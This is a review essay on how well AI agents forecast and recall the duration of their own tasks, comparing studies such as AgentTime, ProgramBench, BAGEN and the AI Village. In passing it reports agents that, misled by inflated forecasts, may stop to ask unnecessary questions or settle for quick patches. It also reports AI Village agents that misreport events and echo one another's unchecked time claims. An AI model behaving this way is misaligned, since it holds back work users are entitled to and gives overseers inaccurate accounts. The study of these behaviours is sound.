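Most of the forecasts were too high, but by much less than the schedules that users complain about. How the question was asked may explain part of that difference. AgentTime addresses the agent as "you" and asks for a number of minutes, whereas the schedules in the user reports appear in project plans, where people usually estimate in days and weeks.

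The exponents are all close to 1. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol and Fable typically forecast that it would take about eight times as long, and Astra about 13 times. This is evidence that the agents don't give the same forecast for every task.

Judging by their bias and deviation, the agents make different kinds of errors. Most of Sol's error is a consistent overestimate, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of it. Fable and Astra have little bias, but their forecasts miss by a factor of nearly three in both directions, so no single correction would fix them.

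All three agents have a median forecast of 15 minutes, although their median runtimes differ by a factor of about two. So Fable's lower bias may be due less to better forecasting than to slower work, which happens to take about as long as the agents expect.

Some of the deviation is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues had agents attempt each problem four times and found that the attempt using the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the attempt using the fewest. If runtimes vary in a similar way, even a forecaster who knew the average runtime of every task would sometimes miss by a noticeable factor.

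The size of the bias also depends on which tasks the test includes. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a blog post about an earlier version of AgentTime, reports that Sol overestimated durations by a factor of 7, compared with about 3 for the same model on a different list of tasks in the October paper. The post found the largest errors on short tasks and realistic forecasts only for tasks lasting several hours, so a list with more short tasks would make the same agent look worse.

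### An hour and a half for every program

Before building the full benchmark, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested agents' forecasts on ProgramBench. Each of its tasks gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access. The researchers used two older models, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and told each agent to write its forecast on the first line before starting work.

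Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs.

| Agent | Mean forecast | Mean runtime | Range of runtimes | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 99 min | 85 min | 10 to 177 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 min | 17.5 min | 5 to 38 min | 1% | 0.19 |

Opus 4.8 looks much better calibrated mainly because its runs lasted about as long as the forecast it usually gives. On its runs under 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did. Forecasts grew as the 0.24 power of actual duration, so a program that took ten times as long got a forecast only 1.7 times as long.

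Both the models and the tasks changed between these tests and the October results, so the rise in exponents from about 0.2 to about 1 doesn't by itself show that models learned to forecast. Every ProgramBench task involves the same kind of work, and GPT-5.5's longest run was less than eight times its shortest. AgentTime mixes exam questions with research projects that can take an agent hours.

A wide mix of tasks makes a high exponent easier to achieve. For example, an agent might predict 1 minute for every exam question and 100 minutes for every programming project. If those are about the right averages, its exponent over the whole set will be close to 1. But its exponent within each group will be 0, because it doesn't distinguish quick tasks from slow ones of the same type. The AgentTime results could come from sorting tasks by type in this way, from a real ability to judge individual tasks,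 or from both.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies, but its results don't settle the question. In a later round of ProgramBench tests, it tended to stop after about 30 minutes whatever the program, which left little variation in runtime to predict, and the researchers give no exponent for it. The older test also differed in that agents made the forecast and did the work in the same turn, which could have influenced how long they worked.

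That later round tested whether more information would improve the agents' forecasts. Sol and Opus 5 made forecasts from the task's text alone, then with the documentation, and then with access to the program and tools for exploring it. Neither became consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts grew longer as it got more information. This suggests that the newer models still struggled to predict which of several similar tasks would take longer, and that the mix of tasks explains at least part of the rise in the exponent. Running Opus 4.8 on the AgentTime tasks would test that explanation directly, as would calculating the newer models' exponents separately for each of the 18 benchmarks, though some have only two or three tasks.

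### The planning fallacy in reverse

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 1994 study of it by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, and note that their agents instead overestimate how long their tasks will take.

This might seem to count against the explanation that models imitate people, but it depends on what they imitate. Suppose a programmer writes that a job will take two weeks and it takes three. A model that learned from that plan and does the job in an hour will overestimate enormously if it also says two weeks. Human optimism makes the forecast a little shorter, and the agent's speed matters far more. Copied human forecasts would therefore still be too long for an agent, so the direction of the error can't rule imitation out. (Models do give longer times when asked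 about a skilled human than when asked about themselves, so they are not simply repeating a human figure.)

People also tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. The ProgramBench forecasts and those of OLMo3-7B resemble this pattern, but the AgentTime forecasts show little of it.

### Too few tokens, too many minutes

Research on other resources finds agents too optimistic. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can predict how much of a budget they will need to finish a task. They recorded five models working without a budget, then replayed each run to the same model one step at a time. At each step, they showed the model what it had used so far and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer that it was impossible to finish within the budget.

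The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that require several searches, software problems, and a simulated warehouse business. The models' ranges often missed the true figure. On the software problems, for example, even the best model's ranges contained it only 44% of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high.

Lin and colleagues measured something different from AgentTime, so the two studies' seemingly opposite results do not necessarily conflict. The budget for the puzzles, searches and software problems was a number of tokens. The warehouse business had a time budget in simulated weeks, 24 of which pass in 12 rounds of decisions. Lin and colleagues never asked how many minutes the agent itself would take.

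They also asked in the middle of a run, while AgentTime asks before the start. The timing doesn't seem to explain the difference in results, because all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their token use when asked to forecast it before starting on software problems. Those agents could inspect the code before forecasting, but the highest correlation between forecast and actual use was still only 0.39.

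An agent that underestimates its own speed can forecast too few tokens and too many minutes for the same task. In a hypothetical case, an agent expects to write 10,000 tokens in 30 minutes but writes 20,000 in 8 minutes.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Time | 30 min | 8 min |
| Tokens per second | 5.6 | 41.7 |

The token forecast is half the actual count and the time forecast is nearly four times the actual duration, so together they imply a speed 7.5 times too slow. A model that doesn't know its own speed could easily make this error. But none of these studies asked the same agent for both forecasts, so we don't know whether agents estimate minutes from tokens or produce the two numbers separately.

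### What a bad forecast could change

A wrong time estimate does little harm if the agent does the work anyway, but it can do more if the agent acts on the estimate. Suppose an agent finishes the first phase of a project in four minutes. It then estimates that the next phase will take one to two weeks, so it asks whether to continue. If that phase would take only 90 seconds, the user has to come back to answer an unnecessary question.

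An agent might also decide that a thorough repair is too much for one session and apply a quick patch, or divide a job into phases that make sense only for human workdays. Large tasks, where the agent's speed would save the most human time, would be affected most, because a forecast of two hours may not discourage an agent but a forecast of three weeks would.

The argument is plausible, but none of the studies here measured the effect. An agent may stop and ask because its developer trained it to check before large changes, because it is unsure what the user wants, or because stopping there is common in human project plans. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving agents the same half-finished project with different forecasts for the remaining work, say ten minutes and two weeks, and counting how often they stop, ask or choose a smaller fix.

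A related test by subaud doesn't answer this question, because it varied the urgency of the prompt and not the forecast. The post argues that an agent with inflated forecasts can't tell whether a deadline is tight, and it reports more bugs when the prompt was urgent. But the forecasts were far too long with or without the urgent wording.

The evidence on token use shows agents carrying on for too long. In runs that eventually failed, the models Lin and colleagues studied still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, so they weren't giving up on the hard ones. However, these benchmark runs had no user to ask for permission, so they can't show how often an agent in ordinary use stops to ask.

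Lin and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended a run as soon as the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most but raised the most false alarms, answering "impossible" at 6.6% of the points it was asked about in runs that later succeeded.

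## Whether the forecasts copy human time scales

According to the imitation explanation, a model estimates the time a person would need for a job, even when the model will do the work itself. Garikaparthi describes the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-4o this way, saying that they give estimates in human-scale minutes for tasks that take seconds.

If models simply copy, their forecasts should come in human units, such as working days and weeks. They should also stay the same whoever does the work, because the text they copy contains only the human figure. And the size of the error should depend on the task. Write H for the time a person needs and T for the agent's runtime. A copied forecast equals H, so

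forecast ÷ runtime = H ÷ T

The error is then the agent's speed advantage.

That advantage can vary a lot between tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had Claude estimate from transcripts how much time people saved by using it. The estimated saving was about 20% for checking diagnostic images, making the work 1.25 times as fast, and 95% for compiling information from reports, making it 20 times as fast. If an agent working alone had the same advantages, a forecast copied from human times would be 25% too long for the images and 20 times the actual duration for the reports.

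The units of a forecast are weak evidence of whether it copies human time scales. Users complain that models give schedules in days and weeks, but the forecasting experiments required answers in seconds or minutes, so they can't show which unit a model would have chosen.

"Human-scale" describes the forecasts for easy tasks better than those for hard ones. The hardest task in Garikaparthi's set was to implement a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, which would take most programmers hours or days. No single-reply task took longer than about 90 seconds, and GPT-5's median forecast was about six times the runtime. At that ratio, the forecast for a 90-second run would be only nine minutes, so GPT-5's forecasts for hard programming tasks were probably far below the human time. The two small open models typically forecast less than their own runtime.

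### Asking about different workers

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko directly tested whether a forecast depends on who does the work. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the text of a task and asked how long it would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". They ran 4,100 fresh sessions without tools and asked one question in each, so a model answering about itself had not seen the question about a human and could not have shortened its answer for contrast.

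Small changes in wording can also move an estimate. The table gives the factor by which each change shifted the average forecast.

| Change in the question | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping "complete" and "finish" | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| "A skilled human professional" becomes "a human expert" | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| "You" becomes "a skilled human professional" | about 4 | about 3 |

If the models were only copying human time scales, the factor in the last row would be about 1. It is three or four, far more than the wording can explain, so these two models were not repeating a human figure when asked about themselves. They also forecast slightly less time for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent", which suggests that they took "you" to mean a machine.

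The most extreme case was a reimplementation of LuaJIT, a fast compiler for the programming language Lua. Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, while Sol forecast 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a human. Both forecasts for a human come to about 4,000 hours, or two working years. Fable's forecast for itself is eight hours, the length of a human working day, though it may be a round number.

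When explaining their estimates for a human, the models occasionally named the person who first did the job, as we would expect if those estimates came from the written history of such projects. For their own estimates, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. Like the Replit agent's account of its own estimate, these explanations are weak evidence of how the models arrived at the numbers.

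The averages combine very different results for short and long tasks. Neither model forecast less time for itself than for a human on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. The main exception was OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its graphical interface, where both models forecast that a human expert would be faster. The models were therefore not applying one fixed discount to human times.

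Copying is hardest to rule out on the short tasks, because a model that gives the same figure for itself and for a person may have taken it from the person. The forecasts were also furthest off on these tasks, but rounding could produce both results. In the quarter of tasks that Fable 5 finished fastest, a run took about 18 seconds. If a model answers in whole minutes, its lowest answer above zero is about three times the actual time, and it may give the same answer for a quick human. Some rounding probably occurred, since Fable 5.1 forecast zero minutes for two tasks in the later AgentTime test. Asking for forecasts in seconds on these tasks would show whether the models expect to be faster than people.

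Forecasts for longer tasks were closer to the actual runtimes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the models copied human time scales. If their claimed tenfold speed advantage over humans is roughly right, copied forecasts for long tasks would be about ten times too long.

### A human figure with too small a discount

A weaker form of imitation survives the experiment. A model might start from the human duration and divide it by some factor d, because its training text also describes AI as fast:

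forecast = H ÷ d

forecast ÷ runtime = (H ÷ T) ÷ d

When d is 1, the model simply copies the human time. Suppose a job takes a person two hours and an agent five minutes, so the agent is 24 times faster. A model that divides the human time by 4 will forecast 30 minutes, which is six times too long. The discount can differ between tasks, and for desktop work it would have to be below 1.

Sol's averages are compatible with this. Its forecasts in the main AgentTime test were about three times too long, and its estimates for humans in the earlier experiment were about three times its estimates for itself. If both ratios held for the same tasks, its estimates for humans would be about nine times its actual runtime, and Sol would have divided by only three when it needed to divide by nine. However, the two ratios come from different experiments, and averages can't show how the model arrived at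 any particular forecast.

The model could instead have learned separate durations for people and agents, with those for agents coming from logs of tool calls. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by adding a human delay to the task description, such as saying that the programmer who did the task before had waited two weeks for a colleague's approval. This makes the human duration longer without making the work harder. A model that starts from the human duration might raise its forecast for itself, while one with separate durations for agents should ignore the delay.

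The experiment also suggests why coding agents' plans contain three-week schedules. A project plan often doesn't say who will do the work, so a model writing one may be estimating how long a human would take. The Replit agent fits this explanation, since it switched from weeks to minutes after a user reminded it that it was an AI, but that is one anecdote. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for the duration of single tasks, not for plans. A direct test would ask for the same plan with and without specifying who will do the work.

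### How well models know human durations

A model can only copy the human durations it has learned. If those are wrong, its forecasts could differ from the true human times and still be copies.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, compared two ways of estimating human completion times without timing any people. Their own method infers a task's difficulty from which AI models solve it. They then convert difficulty into time with a line fitted to tasks whose human durations are known:

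log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were given descriptions of the tasks and asked how many minutes an experienced human would need.

Annotators had sorted the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The two models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely separated the longer problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, the models ordered the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. The difficulty method did better on both, and 92.3% of its Cybench estimates were between half and double the recorded time.

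The prompts may have caused some of these errors. They supplied reference points, such as 5 to 15 minutes for a trivial software fix, and the software prompt told the models to lean towards higher estimates when uncertain. The Cybench prompt also included each task's difficulty label, which would have helped the models order the tasks by duration. The recorded times on Cybench come from whoever solved each task first in a competition, whereas the prompt asked about an experienced researcher working alone, so a correct answer would often be longer than the recorded time.

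Anthropic used a better measure, a set of 1,000 tickets (descriptions of programming jobs) for which developers had logged the time they spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only each ticket's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the logged times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The gap was wider for the correlation of the logarithms, which was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. Adding ten solved examples to the prompt raised the logarithmic correlation only to 0.48 and lowered the rank correlation to 0.39.

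A later test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found closer agreement. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read compressed transcripts of Claude Code sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by METR's staff, with a logarithmic correlation of 0.83, and most were longer. But GPT-5 could see the completed work, which makes this task easier than forecasting. The staff were also guessing how long the work would have taken them without AI, so the agreement doesn't show that GPT-5's estimates were accurate.

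Models therefore know roughly how long tasks take humans, but they tend to guess high. An agent that copied these estimates when forecasting its own time would repeat their errors and also fail to allow for its own speed. Because the estimates are inaccurate, measured human times are a poor standard for detecting this copying. Comparing a model's forecast for itself with the same model's estimate for a human avoids the problem, because the comparison works even if the estimate for a human is wrong.

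### Human illusions without human experience

Models also reproduce human judgments about how long something feels. In a temporal illusion, two equal periods seem to differ in length. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) turns five such illusions from the psychology literature into pairs of short stories. In one pair, Emily spends an evening on household tasks in one story and an equally long evening lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan in the other. The reader has to choose which evening felt longer to her.

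The full set has 6,684 pairs, generated from 115 templates. Sixty people each answered 25 questions from a hand-edited subset of 250, and 14 language models received the same instructions. Some questions asked which events felt longer to the character, and others asked which felt longer to read. The five illusions and two perspectives made ten conditions. People showed the predicted illusion in seven of them, and the models tended to choose the same answers in all seven. Across all ten, the models chose the answer predicted by the literature more often than people did, by an average of 17 percentage points.

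In stories like Emily's evening, people chose the empty period as the one that felt longer to the character 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the models. The models could reach a higher rate without having a stronger illusion. If 70% of people would choose the empty period, a model that always gave the majority answer would choose it every time. Bao and Srikumar suggest something similar as one possible explanation, along with noise in the human answers.

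To check whether the models were reacting to individual words, the researchers also had another model rewrite the stories without words that named or evaluated the difference between the two versions. Three of the five illusions hardly changed. The preference for unfamiliar activities fell but remained well above chance, while the preference for the character's empty evening fell towards chance. The models must therefore have used more than those words for most of the illusions, though in some stories removing the words may have weakened the situation itself.

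One model, Qwen3-32B, referred to psychological research or a named theory in 38.6% of its written reasoning on the hand-edited stories. It chose the predicted answer 80.7% of the time when it made such a reference and 81.7% of the time when it didn't, so explicit recall of the research probably doesn't explain its choices.

A person who picks the ceiling fan can draw on memories of dull evenings, but a model can give the same answer without that experience because people have written about such evenings. Bao and Srikumar therefore describe a model as predicting what would feel longer to a person, and do not claim that it reproduces an internal timing mechanism.

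Their results make it more plausible that agents' forecasts imitate human ones, because they show that models have learned human judgments about time from text, including judgments that are wrong when measured by a clock. But the study involved no estimates in minutes, and the models performed no tasks. The study also gives a reason for caution when an agent's forecasts show a human bias, such as overestimating short durations and underestimating long ones, because the agent could have learned the bias from what people wrote or developed it for a different reason.

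### Retreating to a typical value

One such reason is uncertainty. An agent that can't tell how long a task will take may do best to guess something close to the usual duration. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) fits a model of this kind to tasks in which a language model has to report the size of a stimulus. The answer is a weighted average of the stimulus and a fixed prior belief. Applied to forecasts on a logarithmic scale, with M as the typical duration, the same idea gives

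log(forecast) = w × log(runtime) + (1 − w) × log(M)

The weight w is the compression exponent. Opus 4.8 had an exponent of 0.24 on ProgramBench and usually forecast about 90 minutes. The formula then gives 53 minutes for a 10-minute run and 106 minutes for a 177-minute one. The first forecast is far too long and the second too short, as this account predicts for tasks on either side of the typical value. If the model were copying human durations, its forecasts would be too long wherever the agent is faster than a person. Rebuilding a program from scratch could take a person hours or days, so 90 minutes is also unlikely to be a copied human estimate.

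A narrow range of forecasts can't settle the question, though. Language models also gave too narrow a range when they estimated human durations in studies by Liu and colleagues and by Anthropic, so forecasts copied from such estimates would be too narrow as well. The narrow range also doesn't prove that a model is taking a weighted average of evidence and a prior. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* warns that a pull towards the middle is not enough to show this, and compares the weighted average with a simple linear response that can look much the same.

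The newer agents' forecasts in AgentTime grew almost in proportion to runtime, so these agents weren't using a single typical value for all tasks. They could still have been using a typical value for each kind of task.

Bai and colleagues found that coding agents underestimate how many tokens they will use, which is weak evidence that agents copy human time scales. People don't measure their own work in tokens, so agents have no familiar human figure to copy. If agents overestimated every resource they need, they would overestimate tokens too. Their low token forecasts suggest that the overestimates are specific to time, as we would expect if agents were imitating people. However, agents would also show this pattern if they relied on a typical duration that happened to be too long.

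A better test would use tasks that take the agent the same amount of time but take people very different amounts. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes for each of two jobs of the same general type. The table shows what the agent would forecast under each account, using an illustrative discount of 4 and typical value of 15 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Copied human time | Human time with a discount | Typical value |
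|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours | 15 minutes |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko may already have the data for a version of this test, because they collected runtimes, forecasts and human estimates for Fable 5 and Sol. They could group tasks of the same type with similar runtimes and check whether a model's forecast of its own runtime rises with its estimate of how long a human would take.

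## Estimates of how long a finished task took

Estimating how long a task took should be easier than predicting how long it will take. Before starting, an agent has to guess how many steps it will need, which commands will fail and how long the tests will run. Afterward, the conversation contains a record of what it did. If that record includes the start and end times, the agent can calculate the duration by subtracting.

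Without those times, the record may show little about how long a task took. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* gives the example of a program that takes two minutes to boot and a scan that takes two hours. Each is a single tool call in the transcript, and if neither prints a time, the scan may take up no more text than the boot.

### Early tests without a clock

Garikaparthi tested retrospective estimates, which a model makes after finishing a task, in the same study as the forecasts for tasks lasting seconds. After each task, the model received the task's description and its own response, and had to estimate how many seconds the response had taken to generate. The prompt contained no timestamps.

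GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. The small open model OLMo3-7B came closest, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that took 27. Garikaparthi attributes this to coincidence, citing a correlation of −0.06 between estimates and runtimes. The paper reports the same figure for the model's forecasts, so the correlation may not apply to the retrospective estimates, but coincidence is still a reasonable explanation.

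GPT-5 did much better than when forecasting, where its median estimate was about six times the runtime. GPT-4o did worse. Both models had little evidence of how long the task took. The prompt template has an ellipsis after the response, so they may have seen only the beginning of it, in which case they couldn't judge its length. GPT-5 also spends time on reasoning that isn't part of its response.

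Garikaparthi also had the models complete both tasks in a pair and then choose the one that had taken longer. They did no better than when they guessed beforehand, which Garikaparthi takes as a sign that models gather no information about time while generating text. But many of the pairs had nearly equal runtimes, so even a model with a rough idea of how long each task took could have failed this test.

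The same question followed the six jobs that required tools. The estimates in this table are approximate because they were calculated from the paper's ratios.

| Job | GPT-5's runtime | GPT-5's estimate | GPT-4o's runtime | GPT-4o's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 53 s | 11 min | 8 s | 10 s |
| Debugging | 44 s | 5 min | 12 s | 30 s |
| Data analysis | 41 s | 3 min | 616 s | 30 s |
| Command-line tool | 75 s | 30 s | 615 s | 30 s |
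| Refactoring | 67 s | 31 min | 609 s | 5 s |
| Tests | 57 s | 5 min | 611 s | 10 s |

GPT-4o's estimates all fall between about 5 and 30 seconds, whether the job took 8 seconds or ten minutes. The ten-minute runs probably hit a time limit. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt for these jobs also contained only the description and the response. If a command had hung for nine minutes, the prompt would have contained no sign of it, and 30 seconds would have been a sensible guess from the text.

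Garikaparthi concludes that retrospective estimates were worse than forecasts. That is true of GPT-4o, but GPT-5's typical error on the six jobs fell slightly, from a factor of about 9 before the work to about 7 after it. We can infer little from either result about an agent that can look back over a full transcript, which Claude Code and Codex normally provide.

### Removing the evidence in stages

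Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested that situation with Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the agents from their forecasting experiment. They chose 23 AgentTime tasks. Ten came from CORE-Bench, where an agent reproduces the results of a published study from its code, and three from TUA-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal. The other ten were multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, which agents had to answer without looking anything up.

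For each task, the researchers took the agent's run with no requested duration and asked, "How long did it take you to complete this task?", requesting an answer in minutes. They collected two independent answers per task under each of five conditions, which provided progressively less evidence.

| Condition | What the model receives | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools and one that returns the elapsed time |
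| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, sent without the harness | None |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other explicit time cues | None |

Using a copy means that each answer starts from the same finished run and no answer can influence another.

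In the Oracle condition, where the tool returns the answer, the estimates were almost exact. This confirms that the agents understood the question and would use a time reading if they had one.

The Native condition removes that tool, but the agent can still check the current time or look at when it created its files. In Context-only, it can do neither and must rely on what is already in the conversation. Replay also removes the harness, to test whether Claude Code or Codex was supplying something missing from the transcript. None of these changes made much difference. In Replay, Sol's deviation (the typical factor by which its estimates missed) was 1.07, or about 40 seconds on a ten-minute run.

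The estimates became much worse in the Scrubbed condition. Sol's deviation rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. This was an increase of about 2.5-fold for Astra, whose estimates had been nearly exact before the scrubbing, and about 1.9-fold for Fable, whose estimates had already been off by a factor of about 1.4.

An earlier round of these experiments gave less clear results. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that agents' estimates became slightly worse without tools, significantly worse when the researchers replayed the transcript outside the harness, and twice as bad again without timestamps. The post concludes that agents rely on their harness as well as on timestamps. The October paper, which uses a different selection of tasks and newer versions of some models, doesn't support the conclusion about the harness.

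In the Scrubbed condition, when a reply contained no number, the researchers asked once more for a best estimate. They did this for 29 of Astra's 46 replies and 8 of Fable's, but for none of Sol's, even though Sol had the largest errors. The deviation doesn't reflect whether an estimate took a second request, although a user would probably prefer an agent that admits it can't tell how long a task took.

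### Why short questions cause most of the error

The GPQA questions account for most of Sol's and Astra's error in the Scrubbed condition. Without them, the deviations are 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

These figures also allow a calculation of the error on the GPQA questions alone. Deviation is a geometric mean, so its logarithm is an ordinary average over the tasks, and 10 of the 23 tasks are GPQA questions:

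log(deviation on all tasks) = 10/23 × log(deviation on GPQA) + 13/23 × log(deviation on the rest)

| Agent | All 23 tasks | 13 longer tasks | 10 GPQA questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.38 | 1.7 | about 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 2.6 | 1.4 | about 6 |
| Fable 5.1 | about 2.6 | 2.0 | about 4 |

A factor of 24 could mean that Sol estimated twelve minutes for a run of 30 seconds, or five seconds for a run of two minutes. With the time cues in place, Sol's deviation on the same questions can't have been more than about 1.2, or its average over all 23 tasks would have been higher than 1.07.

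These runs are short, so some of the error probably comes from rounding to whole minutes, as with the forecasts for short tasks. (The paper's introduction describes the short questions as padded to a requested time. That appears to be a mistake, since the experiment used natural runs.)

Besides removing times from the Scrubbed transcripts, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko left out the model's encrypted reasoning, presumably because they couldn't search it for time cues. Providers return some of a model's reasoning in this form, which a harness can send back to the model but cannot read. On a reproduction task, the transcript still contains the commands and their output. On a science question, the agent spends most of its time thinking, so without the reasoning the transcript may contain little more than the question and the letter of the answer. A model can't tell from that letter how long it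 spent thinking.

The smaller errors on the other 13 tasks suggest that a long transcript helps even when it contains no times. An agent that can see that it installed several packages, ran an analysis and fixed two errors can estimate how long such steps usually take. Astra's estimates for these tasks were the best, although it can't have been confident in them. It gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, and only 20 of the 46 were about GPQA questions, so at least 9 of the replies without a number were about the longer tasks.

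A low deviation on 13 tasks doesn't prove that the agents estimated each duration separately. If the runs were of similar length, agents could look accurate by giving a similar answer every time, as with Opus 4.8's forecasts on ProgramBench. Calculating how steeply the estimates rise with runtime, as the researchers did for forecasts, would show whether that happened here.

### Time cues in an agent's transcript

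Ofengenden and Andriushchenko searched the logs for anything that could indicate the time, and found at least one cue in every transcript they examined. Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Some kinds of cue are much more useful than others.

The best evidence of how long a task took is absolute timestamps, which appear in file listings, build logs and the history of code changes. If the agent saves one file at 21:41 and its last file at 22:06 during a run, it worked for at least 25 minutes. It may have worked longer, since it could have spent time before saving the first file or after saving the last. File listings often give times only to the minute, so they are of little use for a run that lasted 20 seconds.

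Tools also report how long they took. Adding up these figures gives a minimum for the task's duration, but often a very low one. In the ProgramBench runs described in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, thinking and generating text took more than 80% of the wall-clock time, so even exact durations from every tool would have added up to less than a fifth of the total.

The researchers also counted remarks in the agent's own reasoning, such as "this should take about ten minutes". These remarks are forecasts rather than measurements, so an agent that later relies on one to say how long the task took will be wrong by the same amount as the forecast.

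### Estimating time from the length of the transcript

A transcript's length can also indicate how long a run took, since more steps usually take more time. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the agents' retrospective estimates with a count of the visible events in the transcript. Both comparisons used logarithms.

In Claude Code, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own estimates. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. Counting events would therefore have ranked the runs by duration at least as well as the agents did. Converting the count into minutes would also require knowing how long an event usually takes, and correlation doesn't measure how accurate that conversion is.

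The lower correlations in Codex may be due more to the runs than to the harness. The GPT models' runtimes varied little in the preliminary studies, which would weaken the correlation of both the event count and the agents' estimates with actual runtime.

These results mean that an agent could correctly estimate how long a task took without any awareness of time during the run. It might have subtracted one timestamp from another, or noticed that the transcript was long and answered with a large number. The second method is close to the proposal by Wang and colleagues that models infer elapsed time from the amount of text.

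*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* argues that agents' estimates reflect more than transcript length. After controlling for length, estimates made within the session still correlated with runtime at 0.4, so among runs with equally long transcripts, agents tended to give higher estimates for the ones that had taken longer. But the timestamps were still visible in those sessions and could have supplied the extra information. The October paper concludes more cautiously that the correlations don't establish whether the estimates contain any information beyond transcript length.

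Repeating the calculation on transcripts without time cues would be a better test. Another would be to give one agent's transcript to a different model and ask how long the run took. If the second model did just as well, the first agent's estimate would not show that it has information about its own work beyond what the transcript contains.

### Pauses and copied estimates in AI Village

An agent can't tell how long it waited from the length of its transcript, because a pause adds about as much text whether it lasts one minute or thirty. Many such pauses occur in AI Village, an experiment that the charity AI Digest has run since April 2025. Its agents, built on models from several companies, each have their own computer and work towards goals over days or weeks.

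Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each prompt contains the agent's notes to itself, its recent actions and thoughts, and recent messages from a group chat with the other agents. After every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then begins a new session with its updated notes. If it didn't note when it started a job, it may no longer have the start time.

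AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes a timestamp for each event, so readers can compare the agents' statements with the real times. The documentation recommends doing so because agents sometimes misreport what happened.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes the agents as perfectly calibrated about their working time when timestamps were present. Across 6,070 logged pauses, in which an agent had chosen to stay idle, the post reports that the gap between estimate and reality "more than doubles". This could mean either that the estimates were typically off by more than a factor of two or that the error was more than twice as large as usual. Under both readings, the agents' estimates were less accurate when they had only the pause itself to judge from.

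The agents also copied one another's estimates. An agent that had seen another's estimate typically gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched controls. In one case, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

Copying another agent's estimate is reasonable for an agent that has no clock reading, since the other agent might have one. It did little harm here because the original estimate was only about 8% too high. But someone reading the chat would see three agents agree on a duration that only one of them had estimated, and that agreement would have made the figure look more reliable even if it had been off by an hour.

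These observations come from logs, not a controlled experiment. Agents in the same chat often work on the same project and see the same messages, so their estimates might be similar even without copying. The post doesn't describe how closely the controls matched the other cases, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between 2 and 19 minutes is due to copying.

### How much a missing clock explains

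The estimates of how long finished tasks took fit the missing-clock explanation. For the same runs, Sol's estimates were nearly exact with its time cues and off by a factor of more than five without them.

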